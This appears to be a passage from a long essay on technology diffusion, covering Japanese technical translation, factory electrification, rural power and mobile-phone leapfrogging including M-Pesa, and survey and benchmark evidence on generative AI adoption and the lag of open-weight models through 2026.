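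The Kagoshima mill shows how hard this had been before. The local lord, Shimazu Nariakira, owned an English book on cotton spinning, but his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu read only Dutch. Translating the book into Dutch took a year, and the mill opened eleven years after Ishikawa's appointment. Japanese also had no words for much of what such books described. Government translators coined new words from Chinese characters, such as *denshin*, or "electric message", for "telegraph". Official dictionaries in the 1860s and 1870s then gave every translator the same vocabulary.

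Juhász and colleagues counted technical books in library catalogues for 33 languages. Of the books available in 1870, 84% were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japan's national library has 706 Japanese technical books published by the end of 1880 and 2,823 published by the end of 1890. Of the translators whose careers the researchers could trace, 74% had worked for the government.

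To test whether the books mattered, they first estimated how much each industry had to learn from Britain. They scored each industry by how closely the wording of 460 English technical manuals matched summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile yarn scored highest, at about 0.15, and lead mining scored below 0.01. They then compared these scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s in 37 countries and regions.

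In Japan, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher had exports that grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity that grew 1.2 points faster. Elsewhere, high-scoring industries generally grew more slowly than others. In regions where people spoke one of the four main technical languages, the relationship between score and growth was about 8 points higher than in the rest, but still only roughly zero. The timing also fits, since Japan's high-scoring industries lagged between 1875 and 1880, as they did in other poor countries, and pulled ahead clearly only by 1895.

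The results hold when Juhász and colleagues leave out textiles or allow for how much steam power each industry used. The effect of the books is still difficult to separate from everything else Japan did, which would have helped the same industries at about the same time. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 40% in 1874 to 91% in 1890. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who could pass on the tacit knowledge missing from books, and it sent students abroad.

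Juhász and colleagues describe technical books as necessary but not sufficient for industrialisation. China published tens of thousands of them after 1949, but its economy did not grow much faster until the late 1970s. Bombay is a reason to doubt that such books were necessary, at least for a single industry. Its mill owners built one of Asia's largest cotton industries with hardly any technical books in Indian languages, because they could hire managers from Lancashire.

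## Electricity and mobile phones as two kinds of network

An electric motor or a telephone is useless until someone builds power stations and cables, or exchanges and masts, and connects users to them. A Bombay mill owner, by contrast, could order a complete factory from Lancashire and run it even if nobody else in the city had one. American factories took nearly forty years after the first public power stations opened to get most of their drive power from electricity, and in 2024 about 655 million people still had no electricity at home. Mobile phones reached most adults in poor countries within about twenty years of the first networks there, although wired telephones had barely spread in a century. Much of the difference comes from how much it costs to connect one more user and how much users have to change before they benefit.

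### From one big motor to many small ones

Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882, mainly to sell electric light. American manufacturers probably began driving machines with electric motors the following year, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

A typical factory of the time had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned a steel line shaft, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, everyone stopped work.

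Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The change suited small workshops, because small steam engines wasted fuel, and mills that could draw power from a distant waterfall. A large factory with an efficient steam engine had little reason to switch.

During the 1890s some owners began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Workers could stop one group without stopping the others. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

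The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With no belts overhead, they could install travelling cranes and better lighting. New buildings could be lighter and only one storey high, because the roof no longer had to hold up the shafts and the machines no longer had to be close to an engine. Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same machines, floor space and workers. He had a commercial interest in electrification, having co-founded a motor company, but other engineers also said that saving power had become a minor reason to electrify.

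Unit drive took another two decades to become common. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and had to redesign them for motors. Engineers were still arguing about the merits of group drive in 1926.

### David's explanation of the delay

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to explain why computers had not visibly raised productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David argued that electricity had shown the same delay. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning many industries use them and they prompt further inventions. Firms gain little by putting such a technology into an old system. They need complementary investments, such as new buildings, skills and ways of organising work, which take decades.

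The timing in American factories fits his argument well. The electric shares in the table are calculated from horsepower figures that Devine compiled in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, and the other two columns are indexes set at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
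|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 to 15% in each of the first three decades, then by 72% in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, suddenly rose by half. By 1939 the electric share had reached 86%.

These shares somewhat overstate how much of the work electricity did. A motor that drives a group of machines has to handle only their average load, since they rarely all need full power at once. With unit drive, each machine has its own motor, which must handle that machine's peak load, so total motor capacity could be five to seven times as large. Part of the rise in the 1920s therefore reflects the switch to unit drive, though David considered that switch the important event anyway.

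David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mostly to old factories that still worked. Replacing a working steam engine and its shafts was rarely profitable, so owners often added motors to what they already had. They built fully electric plants only when investment boomed in the 1920s. Power also had to become cheaper. Utilities brought prices down with large steam turbines, and the share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

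Evidence from individual factories shows similar obstacles. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used state reports on manufacturers in North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills with steam engines switched more readily than mills with water wheels, whose owners had sunk more money into their existing source of power. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or single owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped too, but only within about 30 kilometres. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not, and night shifts and better products do not explain the difference.

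### Was reorganisation really so slow?

David and Wright accept that changes in the labour market, as well as electricity, contributed to the surge in productivity in the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Their evidence for electricity's role is how widespread the surge was, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Damron cites estimates that electrification explains between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929, after allowing for extra labour and capital.

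Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge the account more directly in *Powering Up Productivity*. They suggest that electricity may have spread slowly at first because it wasn't yet worth buying in most places. Using data from large American urban counties between 1890 and 1940, they compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with those that had used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and far from them. The heavy users had the most to gain from cheap electricity. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a plant had widened the productivity gap in their favour by about 10%.

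These gains appeared soon after electricity arrived. Within about ten years, the industries that benefited were also using more capital and a different mix of workers. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay that David had found. Electricity therefore seems to have been slow to raise national productivity because cheap power took a long time to reach most places, while factories that could get it adapted fairly quickly.

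This weakens David's claim that reorganising work inevitably takes decades, but does not refute it. A 10% difference between industries is small compared with the 72% rise in output per hour in the 1920s. Some of the factories near hydroelectric plants were probably new ones with no old shafts to remove, which would fit David and Wright's explanation. The practical lesson does change, however, because cheaper power would have sped up the transition much more if the main obstacle was the high price of power than if it was old equipment and habits.

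Britain and Japan caught up quickly once they had cheap power, which also suggests that reorganisation need not be slow. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade electricity supplied about the same share of power in its factories as in American ones. Japan's switch to electricity was more complete than America's by 1930, although it had relied entirely on foreign technology. Many Japanese weaving workshops had been too small for a steam engine and went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors. Both countries could copy a system that American engineers had spent decades working out.

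David applied the comparison to computers with some success. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he judged that American businesses in the late 1980s had got about as far with computers as factories had with electricity around 1900. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but the improvement faded after about a decade. Writers on AI now use the same analogy.

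### People still without electricity

Electricity spread more slowly to homes and farms than to factories. Only 3% of American homes had electric light around 1900, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1930, when electricity supplied almost 80% of the power in American factories, only about 10% of farms had it. A line to a factory brought a power company a large customer, but the same length of line in the countryside might reach two or three families who wanted a few lamps. Most American farms got electricity only after the federal government began offering cheap loans for rural lines in the 1930s.

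Much of rural Africa has the same problem today. The World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026) reports that 655 million people, or about 8% of the world's population, had no electricity in 2024. More than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. SEforALL's *Tracking SDG7* (2026) reports a much higher world total of 1,141 million for 2010, but nearly all the improvement since then has been outside sub-Saharan Africa. In the region's rural areas, the number of people without electricity rose from 376 million to 447 million over the same period.

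The number of people without electricity can rise even as utilities connect more people, because the population is growing. Worldwide, 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, according to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*. On current trends, 644 million people will still lack it in 2030.

The World Bank notes that many families living near a power line cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring inside the house. Those who do connect may use very little electricity or have power for only a few hours a day, but access figures count them the same as a household with a refrigerator and an electric cooker.

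### Why masts spread where wires had not

A wired telephone has the same problem as a rural power line, because the company must run a pair of copper wires to every subscriber. A mobile phone mast serves everyone within range, often several kilometres in each direction. Suppose that a mast costs *F* a year, including interest and fuel, and that *N* people live within its range. If a share *s* of them subscribe, the cost of the mast per subscriber is:

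$$\frac{F}{sN}$$

In an invented example, a mast costs $30,000 a year and covers 5,000 people. The annual cost per subscriber is $60 if 10% of them subscribe and $10 if 60% do. Another subscriber adds almost nothing to the total cost until the mast is too busy to carry more calls. Neighbours on a wired network can share poles and an exchange, but each new subscriber needs a line. If a line to a remote house costs $100 a year, the hundredth customer costs the company nearly as much as the first.

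Economists call it leapfrogging when people adopt a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces. India had fewer than one telephone per hundred people in 1994 and got its first mobile networks the following year. By 2012 it had more than 70 telephone subscriptions per hundred people, nearly all of them mobile. Nigeria had about half a million telephone lines for about 120 million people in 2000, and a little over a decade later it had more than 100 million mobile subscriptions. Subscription counts exaggerate the number of users, because many people keep two or three SIM cards to use different companies' prices, but the growth was still very large.

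Competition helped mobile phones spread. State monopolies owned the wired telephone networks in most poor countries, and customers often waited years for a line. Governments generally licensed several mobile companies, which had to compete for customers. It is hard to say how far wired telephones would have spread under the same rules, though few private companies chose to lay copper lines in the countryside when they had the chance.

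Prepaid billing let mobile companies sell to people they would otherwise have turned away. A monthly contract requires a credit check, an address for the bill and usually a bank account. A prepaid customer buys a small amount of credit, often from a street stall, and can't make calls once it runs out. The company cannot lose money on unpaid bills, and a customer with an irregular income does not run up debts. In most countries the caller pays for the call, so people with no credit left could still receive calls. Many also rang a friend and hung up before the friend answered, as a free signal to call back.

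Handsets became cheaper because manufacturers could sell the same models worldwide. Most countries adopted GSM, a digital standard developed by European engineers, so a phone designed for one market worked in many others. Nokia launched its 1100 in 2003 with poorer countries in mind, giving it a built-in torch and a keypad that kept out dust. It sold about 250 million of them. In 2005 Motorola agreed to supply phones to mobile companies in developing countries for less than $40 each. People who could not afford even that often shared a phone or paid a neighbour for each call.

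Mobile phones also required few changes from their users. A trader who bought one could ring a supplier that afternoon, without rebuilding her shop or retraining anyone. A factory owner who bought an electric motor in 1900 saved only a little on coal until he rearranged the whole building. Some businesses later reorganised around phones, but people had a good reason to buy one before then.

Leapfrogging still left poor countries dependent on older kinds of infrastructure. Masts need electricity, and in places without a grid many run on diesel generators. In villages without power, people often pay a shopkeeper to charge their phones. Submarine cables carry over 99% of international data traffic, and a damaged cable can cut off much of a country, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). 5G, the newest kind of network, was available to 12% of Africans in 2023, compared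 with 74% of Europeans.

### M-Pesa

People in poorer countries also found new uses for mobile phones. The best-known example is M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone.

M-Pesa began as a joint project between the British company Vodafone and its Kenyan affiliate, Safaricom, with some money from the British government's aid department. It was originally meant to let small borrowers repay loans by phone. During a trial that started in 2005, customers found other uses, such as sending money to relatives. Safaricom dropped the loan repayments and launched the service in March 2007 with the slogan "Send money home". M-Pesa therefore had partly British origins, but Kenyan customers found the use that made it successful.

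To send money, a customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the same amount to the customer's phone. The customer transfers it to another phone using a simple menu and a PIN, and the recipient collects cash from an agent nearby. This works on the cheapest handset and needs no bank account or internet connection. Many Kenyans worked in cities and had previously sent cash to their families in the countryside with friends or bus drivers. By August 2009 the service had more than 7 million registered accounts in a country of about 40 million people.

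The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. They compared households by how many new M-Pesa agents had opened nearby. Their estimate would be too high if agents chose places that were about to do well anyway, which is hard to rule out completely.

M-Pesa needed more organisation than ordinary phone calls did. Safaricom had to recruit thousands of agents and make sure they had enough cash, and Kenya's central bank had to let a phone company handle money without a banking licence. The service failed in South Africa, where far more people already had bank accounts than in Kenya and the rules were stricter. Vodafone's subsidiary there launched it in 2010 and gave up in 2016.

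Mobile payments have since helped some families get electricity without waiting for the grid. Companies in Kenya sell small solar panels with lamps and a phone charger. Customers pay in daily instalments through M-Pesa, and the company can switch the system off remotely if they stop. The panels avoid the cost of running a wire to each home, as mobile phone masts do. But a small panel replaces only part of what a power line provides, because it cannot run a cooker or a workshop full of machines.

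### Coverage and use of the internet

Mobile networks also brought the internet to places that had never had a wired connection. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), estimated that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world's population, were using the internet in 2025 and that 2.2 billion were not. Odendaal (2026) reports in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* that only 23% of people in low-income countries were online.

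Most people who do not use mobile internet live where it is available. According to GSMA (2025), the trade association of mobile operators, mobile internet covers 96% of the world's people. About 300 million people live outside coverage, while 3.1 billion have coverage but do not use it. The number of users had risen slightly, to 4.8 billion, by the end of 2025, according to GSMA Intelligence's summary of *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2026*.

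The trade association's count of users is more than a billion lower than ITU's, mainly because it includes only people who use mobile internet on their own device. ITU also counts people who go online at work or on a relative's phone. Mobile operators have an interest in saying that their networks are no longer the problem, since that shifts attention to issues such as taxes on handsets. But ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) also describes mobile broadband coverage as nearly universal, while noting that its quality varies.

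Cost is the most obvious reason for the gap between coverage and use. About 2 billion of the 3.1 billion people who have coverage but do not use it lack a device that can go online, according to BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier*. The cheap handsets that spread phone calls and M-Pesa are mostly useless for browsing the web, and a smartphone costs a poor family much more. In Africa only about 9% of people lack mobile broadband coverage, but nearly a billion have it and do not use it, according to WeeTracker's *Mobile Coverage Reaches 91% Of Africans Yet 1 Billion Remain Offline* (2026).

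The other third of the 3.1 billion already have a suitable device, so the price of a phone does not keep them offline. Some cannot afford data, and others lack the skills to use the internet, worry about fraud or find little of interest in their own language. Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?* reports that in low- and middle-income countries, rural adults are 25% less likely than urban ones to use mobile internet, and women 14% less likely than men. People can learn to make a phone call in a minute and can speak any language on it, but most of the internet is useful only to those who can read.

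## Generative AI since 2022

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Few people outside the field had used it before 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. By May 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Most of these users relied on it for only a small part of their work, and most people in poorer countries did not use it.

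Anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT, but only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can build anything comparable. The companies among them that let the public download their models were roughly four to ten months behind the leaders in 2026, depending on the test.

### The first 100 million users

In the foreword to its 2026 report, WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says ChatGPT reached 100 million users in "just a month". The usual figure is two months. It comes from analysts at the bank UBS, who used web-traffic data to estimate that about 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, its second full month. The shorter figure may come from a misreading of "100 million monthly users". Two months is better supported, but it is still an outside estimate, and it counts people who tried ChatGPT only once. OpenAI did not announce 100 million weekly users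 until November 2023, and it reported more than 300 million in December 2024.

ChatGPT could spread this fast because its users already had nearly everything they needed. Early computer users had to buy an expensive machine, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran in a browser on any phone or laptop. People who later paid for it used the bank cards and app-store accounts they already had. Users also had little to learn, since they could type questions in everyday language.

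Generative AI also depends on older networks that many people still lack. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use it. The companies that run the models have also had to build a great deal. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, or about 1.3% of American GDP, according to TechInformed.

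### Comparison with the personal computer and the internet

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They modelled their questions on those the US government had used to track computer use since 1984, so that the answers would be comparable.

About 40% of these adults were using generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached about the same level after three. Adoption at work was similar, since 27% of workers used generative AI after two years and 25% used computers after three. Outside work, generative AI was far ahead of computers, at 34% against 5%, probably because it cost so much less to try.

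The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the 2024 figure for all adults to 45% and concluded that generative AI had also spread faster than the computer at work. In the newest survey, generative AI had reached 62% of adults in three and a half years. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%.

The size of generative AI's lead in these comparisons is uncertain because it depends heavily on the starting dates. Bick and colleagues counted from what they considered the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the spread of computers look slower. But OpenAI began selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020. Counting from then,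 generative AI took about six years to reach 62%, hardly faster than the internet. ChatGPT is the more sensible starting point, because GPT-3 was a product for programmers.

### Trying it and relying on it

Estimates of AI use vary widely because surveys count different things. The most detailed American evidence is in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which continued the earlier survey with about 5,000 people each quarter. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports measures of working time from the same survey. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) covers a larger Gallup poll of 23,717 employees.

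| What the figure measures in the United States | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | May 2026 | 62% | Bick and colleagues |
| Employees who use AI at work, however rarely | February 2026 | 50% | Tech Newsday |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39% | The FRED Blog |
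| Employees who use AI at work every day | February 2026 | 13% | Tech Newsday |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours that it saved | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

A saving of 2.2% is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. Workers estimated the time saved themselves, and nobody can be sure how long a task would have taken without AI. All these surveys probably also miss some use, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

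Use of generative AI at work is growing mainly because more people are using it. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who used it in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours it assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. It therefore assisted about 14.5% of a weekly user's working time at the start and 16% at the end. The increase in users accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours, and heavier use per person accounts for the rest.

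Many people who have taken up AI use it only occasionally. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 24% of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, while 30% had not used it at all. Bick and colleagues' figures imply that only about one in eight people who use AI at work do not use it in a given week, so the two surveys probably count different people as users.

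### Which tasks people use it for

To measure use by task, Bick and colleagues also showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. Among workers who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI to do it. Nobody in the survey used it for driving trucks or preparing rooms for patients.

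The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four-fifths of occupations, but in no single task does the share exceed 70%. Even computer programmers, 81% of whom use it, do so for only some of what they do. This matters for the economy, because in the simple model Bick and colleagues use, the total gain in productivity is:

$$\sum_t \omega_t\, a_t\, g_t$$

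Here *ω* is a task's share of all work, *a* is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it, and *g* is how much more productive AI makes them. Suppose a task makes up 2% of all work and AI makes the people who use it for that task 50% more productive. AI then adds 0.2% to national output if a fifth of the people doing the task use it, and 1% if they all do. A very capable model can therefore have little effect on the economy while *a* is low.

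AI's ability to do a task does not reliably predict whether people will use it. Several researchers have scored occupations by how much AI could help with them, and their scores account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use. Clerical workers use AI less than these scores predict, perhaps because they handle private data or have less freedom to choose their tools. Workers who use AI for one task tend to use it for others too. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes effort at first, after which people apply it more widely. If so, use per worker should rise with experience, but the figures so far show only a small increase.

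AI companies can draw on a different source of evidence, people's conversations with their models. The Anthropic Economic Index, from the maker of the Claude models, sorts conversations by the work task they seem to serve. Researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft have done the same for ChatGPT and Copilot. The conversations show what people actually type, but the software that sorts them usually has no information about the user's job. It classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, which the government database lists as a task in the jobs of only 2.4% of workers. Most of those users were probably doing something else, such as drafting a contract or a research report. When Bick and colleagues compared these three sources and their own survey, no two had a correlation above 0.4. Company logs also exclude people who do not use AI, so they cannot show what share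 of an occupation has adopted it.

### Firms

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Changes in the wording of the Census Bureau's question make longer comparisons unreliable. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces these changes. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of companies with at least 250 employees said yes. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. The new question probably accounts for most of that jump, because it also covers things like marketing and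 accounts. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The result fell only slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%, before rising again.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Bureau's survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. Firms as a group seem to predict their own adoption well. They expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.7% in late June.

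A Federal Reserve comparison of American surveys (2026) includes an estimate that firms using AI employ 78% of workers, while the Census Bureau finds that 18% of firms use it. TechInformed attributes the gap to large employers, which make up a small share of firms but a large share of jobs. Firm size can explain only part of the gap, because weighting the Bureau's answers by employment raises its figure only to 32%. The rest must come from differences in the questions or in who answered them. For example, a manager asked about the last two weeks may not know that many employees use ChatGPT.

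Surveys of senior executives also find high rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, though they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Workers who say AI saves them time may still be right, because a 2% saving spread across a workforce would be hard for an executive to notice, and some of the saved time may not go into more work.

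Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, combines annual national surveys of firms with at least ten employees. Across the EU, 7.7% of these firms used AI in 2021 and 20% in 2025. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports a 2025 range of 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. An analysis by the European Commission's research centre, which Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană* covered in Romanian, puts AI use at about 30% among both firms and workers in 2026. Among workers, the share was about 40% in office jobs and 6% in the most routine jobs.

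The share of German firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a single year, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the national statistics office. Only 18% of the firms that didn't use AI had even considered it. Of the firms that had considered it, 65% said they lacked the knowledge and 36% said it cost too much. Those that lacked the knowledge resemble the American factory owners who could buy an electric motor before they knew how to rearrange a factory around it.

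Few firms have reorganised their work around AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 American business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme and are not typical of small businesses. It found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### Rich and poor countries

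Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison between countries. It uses anonymous data from its own software to estimate the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Diffusion* how they adjust these data to account for people who use phones or other companies' devices. Their estimates covered 147 economies and rose strongly with GDP.

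| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) describes adoption as growing nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points, with gains of 1.8 in the North and 1.0 in the South, but adoption in both grew by about 8% from its starting level. Over the whole period in the table, use in the North stayed at roughly 1.75 to 1.8 times use in the South, so poor countries did not catch up or fall much further behind in relative terms.

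Use varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, at 70.1%, and the United States 21st, at 31.3%. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia the figure is below 10%. Income and internet access explain much of this variation, but language matters too. Use is lower than expected in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages make up little of models' training text. Microsoft attributes some of the recent growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to models getting better at Asian languages.

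Microsoft's figure for the United States is half the 62% that Bick and colleagues found in a survey. The age ranges differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Microsoft directly observes only the use of its own products and estimates the rest, so its numbers are probably better for comparing countries than for judging how many people use AI in any one of them. Even these comparisons are weaker for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data are less certain.

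### How far behind the followers are

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading American companies keep theirs closed, so customers can send requests to these models but cannot download them. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so their distance from the frontier is also a rough guide to how far behind Chinese developers are. The guide is only rough because some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed.

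Researchers usually express this distance in months. The method resembles the usage lag, which compares a country's use of a technology with the earlier American level. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model on date *D* and it gets a certain score on a test. If *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well, the lag is:

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

In June 2026, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 on a widely used index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to a chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago a closed model reached 51, and GLM's developers may need much longer than that to reach 60.

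Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Other tests give longer lags.

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's combined index | 4 months |
| Nine tests with published questions | 4–6 months |
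| Questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The furniture result comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The results for published and private questions come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The difference between the published and private results is probably the most informative finding here, because developers can train a model on published questions or very similar ones, deliberately or by accident. If that explains why open-weight models do better on published tests, a lag of eight to ten months is more accurate for new problems. Both figures may still be too low, since companies test models internally for some time before releasing them.

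Developers' own results need similar caution. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the tests. A model of that size also needs a cluster of expensive chips, so most people could not run it on their own machines, even though they are free to download it.

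The lag was much longer in the early years. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimates that open-weight models did not match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after its release. The LessWrong analysis found the gap smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Followers have therefore stayed fairly close since then without catching up.

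### Papers, people, copying and chips

Followers can stay so close partly because much of the knowledge is public. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. But DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained R1, and rivals everywhere could use that account.

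Papers leave out a lot of practical know-how, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or which promising ideas fail. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, as printers from Mainz did when they set up shops elsewhere. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which released a competing model about two years later.

Followers can also learn from the leading models. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, in violation of its terms of use. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but it is hard to sell answers to millions of customers and keep competitors from collecting any. But distillation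 works only on models that are already available, so a company that relied on it would always be somewhat behind.

Chips are easier for a government to control, because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules. Like Britain's old bans on exporting machinery, the controls encouraged people to find ways round them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a slower chip for China that complied with the first rules. The American government restricted that chip too in October 2023, but DeepSeek still used about 2,000 of them to train the model that matched GPT-4o the following year.

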